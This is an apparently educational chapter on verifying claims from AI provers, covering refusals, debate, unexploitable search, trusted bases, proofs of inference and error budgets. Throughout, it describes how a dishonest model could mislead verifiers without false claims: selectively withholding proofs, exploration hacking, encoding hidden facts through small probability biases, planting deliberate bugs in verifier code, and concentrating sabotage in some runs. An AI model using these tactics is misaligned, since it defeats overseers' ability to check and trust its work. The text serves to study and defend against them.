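A sound protocol keeps dishonest provers from getting false claims accepted. They can still refuse to help or, when a question has several true answers, choose the one that serves them best. The guarantee fails if there is an error in something the protocol doesn't check, such as the verifier's own software.

### When every prover refuses

Suppose a firm counts as clean if at most 5 percent of its 10,000 records show a breach. The verifier asks for a proof that the firm is clean, and every available model either sends a list that fails the random checks or sends nothing. The verifier rejects the claim, but it should record the result as "no answer" because the rejection doesn't show that the firm exceeds the 5 percent limit.

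A refusal to provide a proof can still be evidence. If one firm in ten is an offender, and the models normally prove 95 percent of clean firms to be clean, a firm without a proof has about a 69 percent chance of being an offender. This figure is reliable only if the models keep behaving as they have in the past, and a model can harm a clean firm by withholding its proof.

The verifier must still decide what to do when no model supplies a proof. Suppose it licenses firms, and one firm in ten is an offender. Licensing an offender does 20 million euros of harm, while turning away a clean firm does 1 million. If no model ever supplies a proof, licensing every firm does an average of 2 million euros of harm per firm, and turning every firm away does 0.9 million. Turning firms away is the better default, but the models can then cause an average of 0.9 million euros of harm per firm by withholding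 proofs, without making any false claims. If the default is to grant licences, withholding proofs gets every offender licensed. Ideally, the default would be the worst outcome under the models' objectives, but the verifier may not know those objectives.

Inaction is worst when delay itself does harm. If a hospital is deciding whether to give a dying patient a new treatment, withholding it can also kill the patient. A doctor who always waits for a proof may then do worse than one who follows unproved advice that is usually right.

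Developers can reward models for accepted proofs, but exploration hacking would defeat this, because training can't reinforce proofs that a model never produces.

Models can also refuse selectively. Suppose 50 of 100 firms are offenders, and ten of the offenders are clients of the model's developer. If the model proves the guilt of the other 40 and outputs nothing about the ten, the verifier accepts only true claims but is still misled about the industry.

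### Choosing among true answers

Many tasks have more than one correct answer. Suppose the verifier wants a program to screen future payments and will accept any program that flags all 1,000 known bribes in a test set. If one acceptable program in 1,000 ignores payments through a particular bank, a random choice among them would have a 0.1 percent chance of having that flaw. A dishonest model can choose a flawed program every time. Soundness doesn't prevent this, because the flawed program passes the test.

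Even a yes-or-no question leaves a prover some freedom in how it argues. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) describe a debater who must show that a bridge is unsafe. The debater can choose true evidence that also suggests the owner neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about. They distinguish the debater's *task objective*, such as winning the debate, from its *latent objective*, which is any other goal it has for the exchange. Their threat model is a debater that pursues the latent objective while keeping its expected task score above a set level.

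In the version of the doubly-efficient debate protocol for human answers that vary, Alice has to state the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1 at each step. An honest Alice estimates this probability by sampling. A dishonest Alice makes the same estimate, then adds a small amount Δ if some hidden fact is true and subtracts Δ if it is false.

The protocol has to tolerate small sampling errors, so it also tolerates small biases. When the result depends only weakly on human opinion (K = 1), Alice can shift every probability by just under 1/2,400 against an honest Bob, and her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation would accept. The information in the transcript about the hidden fact grows in proportion to Δ²T, where Δ is the bias and T is the number of steps, until it reaches a fixed share of all there is to reveal.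 With Δ = 1/2,400, Δ²T reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps.

Holland and colleagues partly address this by letting Bob challenge the average error over the last W steps as well as the error in a single step. A constant bias remains in the average, while random errors mostly cancel. With a window of 256 steps, an Alice who uses the full bias of 1/2,400 wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest Alice with a true claim wins at least three in five. The verifier must do more work to audit the longer window.

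This remedy targets a bias that always points the same way. If Alice added the bias at odd steps and subtracted it at even ones, her average error would be near zero, but an accomplice who knew the pattern could still read the hidden fact. Holland and colleagues therefore claim only to limit the strategy they studied. Their measure also counts information available to a reader, whether or not it changes the reader's mind.

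For a yes-or-no question, the verifier can close most of this channel by having a program read the transcript and show people only the verdict. That doesn't work when people need to use the answer itself, such as code, a contract or a research paper. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that debating whether a paper contains untrue claims might not catch a claim that is true but subtly misleading.

*Unexploitable search* is a proposal from the UK AI Security Institute for making a model choose among good answers at random. A simple way to force a random choice would be to pick a hash function and accept only answers whose k-bit hash is all zeros, which leaves about one acceptable answer in 2^k. But when the answer is a program, its names, comments and spacing can vary in so many ways that k might have to be in the thousands, and nobody has an efficient way to find an answer that passes.

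The proposal instead uses a game. Bob secretly picks a property that might be harmful, such as "ignores one bank", and Alice then writes a program. Alice wins unless her program has the property and Bob can write a similarly good program without it. She doesn't know which property Bob picked, so she does best by varying her programs. With unlimited computing power, she would choose evenly among all the best ones. If every harmful program has a nearly identical harmless version of similar quality, at least half of her programs would be harmless.

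One commenter objected that half is far too few, and that Bob could pick the opposite property and push a well-behaved Alice towards harm. The respondent expected harmful programs to be a small share of the good ones, so choosing evenly among the good programs would rarely produce a harmful one. The respondent mainly hoped to stop a model from serving the same hidden goal across many tasks, and doubted that the game could keep out every back door in a high-stakes setting. The commenter preferred to penalise a model for departing from what a person would have written, but this requires a supply of human work and holds back a model that is more capable than people.

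The game also brings back a form of the honest-prover assumption, because if Bob shares Alice's hidden goal, he can avoid picking the properties that would expose her.

### The trusted base

The *trusted base* is everything that the protocol doesn't check but that must be right for a guarantee to hold. The table gives one failure for each part, using the protocol in which an expert reads 90 random records. In every row, the verifier reaches a false conclusion about the firm. The theorem is still true, because the failure breaks one of its conditions.

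| Part | Failure | A way to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The claim covers the 10,000 records that the firm supplied, and the firm held back 2,000 others | Compare the records with a bank's list of payments |
| Verifier's code | A slip makes the program draw all its samples from the first 5,000 records, and the false entries are in the rest | Have someone else write a second program |
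| Oracle | The expert reads summaries written by a copy of the prover | Give the expert the original records |
| Randomness | The random number generator starts from the same seed every time, so the prover can predict the 90 records | Combine it with a second, independent source |
| Machine | Malware changes "reject" to "accept" on the verifier's screen | Rerun the saved messages on another machine |

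The specification also fails if a formal statement misses the intended meaning, and the machine also fails if any storage survives a rewind.

Errors in the verifier's code can be hard to see. Many proof systems calculate with remainders modulo a prime p, so they treat two numbers that differ by p as equal. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that checks language models using a prime of about 2.1 billion. A dishonest prover could exploit the remainders by making a calculation overflow, so the system has to confirm that every number stays within a safe range. In one of Solberg's tests, a forged proof changed every word that a small model generated. The verifier rejected the proof, but would have accepted it if the range check had been slightly looser. According to Lean's *ArkLib*, a project to verify proof systems formally, such bugs can be catastrophic because they let an attacker prove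 false statements.

If a model wrote the verifier's code, any bug in it may be deliberate. Many programs pass the same tests, and a dishonest model can choose one with a weakness that it or a copy of it can exploit. Whoever runs the verifier can ask for a machine-checked proof that the code does what the protocol requires. They then have to trust the proof checker, the statement of what the protocol requires and the compiler. This helps if those are simpler than the code or if more people have examined them.

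### Proofs of inference

A customer who uses a model over the internet can't see which model answers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) warns that a routing service might secretly substitute another model to save money, or that an attacker might tamper with the response. A *proof of inference* is a cryptographic argument that a model with stated weights produced a particular output from a particular input.

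In Solberg's system, the provider first publishes a fingerprint of the weights. When it answers a request, it commits to the intermediate results with hash trees and uses the sum-check protocol to prove that each layer follows from the one before. Solberg replaces the model with a whole-number version that always gives the same result for the same input, which avoids the rounding differences that also arise in refereed delegation.

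Proving used to be far too slow for everyday use. The reported times in the table come from different hardware and cover somewhat different tasks. *DiFR* (2025) collected the figures in the first two rows, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives the third.

| System | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose compiler (2025) | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2,646 seconds per token |
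| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion | 803 seconds per pass, plus 986 seconds to commit |
| zkLLM, in a 2026 comparison | Llama 2, 7 billion | 388 seconds per inference |
| Anthropic's FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | About 1 second per 111 tokens, in batches |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |

Generating a proof with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to process the same text. Both systems rely on hash functions, so the recent attacks on elliptic curves don't affect them. Solberg notes that zkLLM uses pairings, which those attacks may threaten.

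The whole-number version is also a slightly different model. Solberg found that its most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3 percent of positions, and it scored 1.4 percentage points lower on a broad knowledge test. A proof can be valid even when a worse conversion has ruined the model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that an early conversion of the small model TinyLlama produced nonsense. A proof would have correctly shown that this output came from the converted model.

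Song avoids the conversion by checking random parts of the ordinary computation and allowing for rounding. The chance of accepting a bad response is at most 2^−40, even if the provider makes 2^64 attempts. But by default, a response counts as bad only if at least half the computation or half the generated tokens break the rules. A provider could replace 49 percent of the tokens in every response and always pass. Lowering the threshold to 10 percent makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work.

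A proof of inference certifies that a model ran correctly, not that its answer is true. If the model overlooks record 6,412, or has learned to write "clean" because a faulty grader rewarded it, the provider can still prove that the model wrote "clean" about a firm that is an offender. Song explicitly excludes from its guarantee the truth of information from outside tools and the case of a model that deliberately cuts its own reasoning short. Song's system also lets the provider keep part of the prompt secret, so the provider could include an instruction to favour certain firms and still produce a valid proof. Proving that a program ran correctly proves its answer true only when the output is correct by definition, as with a fixed formula that flags split payments.

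Proofs of inference are still useful to a verifier that relies on evidence about particular models. For example, if tests showed that two models tend to miss different breaches, the verifier can use the proofs to confirm that those two models wrote the reports and that the provider didn't run the cheaper one twice.

A server can also use refusals to select its output. Language models often choose each word partly at random, and Sable derives the random numbers from a value that the customer supplies. Solberg points out that a server could refuse requests until the random numbers produce a convenient output. If it answers only one request in ten, it can choose the most convenient of ten genuine outputs. A customer can guard against this by counting refusals.

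### An error budget

If models submit a billion false claims and a protocol accepts each with probability at most 2^−40, the expected number of false acceptances is at most about 0.001. If the bound is 1 percent instead, the expected number could be as high as ten million.

This budget has to count every submission, including those the verifier rejects, so a limit on attempts is part of the guarantee.

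When a formula can settle a claim, reducing the error adds little to the verifier's work. It adds more when experts have to judge the records. If a false verdict requires false entries in more than 5 percent of the records, the verifier needs 90 expert judgements to reduce the error to about 1 percent, and about 540 to reduce it to 2^−40. A verifier limited to 100 judgements has to accept the larger error or check fewer firms.

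An average error rate of 1 percent can be acceptable when mistakes are small and the prover doesn't choose where they occur. Buhl and colleagues rely on an error rate only in settings they call low-stakes, where a few bad decisions can do little damage. Suppose an agent has an average error rate of 1 percent and would need 50 bad actions in a run of 1,000 to sabotage a research project. If its errors were independent, it would practically never make 50 in one run. But an agent that takes 50 bad actions in every fifth run and none in the others also averages 1 percent. Buhl and colleagues reset the datacentre between runs to make coordination harder, though they note that copies of the same system might coordinate anyway.

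When one failure is catastrophic, we learn almost nothing about a dishonest prover from its average error rate. Suppose one of the billion claims is that a new control program for a power grid is safe. A model that lies only about this claim has an error rate of one in a billion, and the grid still fails. A soundness error of 2^−40 limits the chance of accepting that specific claim if it is false, even if the model chose to lie about it because it mattered most.

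Flaws in the trusted base need to be counted separately from the protocol's error because one flaw can affect every claim. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the verifier's code has a bug that lets provers pass any false claim raises the expected number of false acceptances from 0.001 to about a million. Reducing the protocol's error from 2^−40 to 2^−80 would barely change that total, while halving the chance of such a bug would cut it by about half a million.
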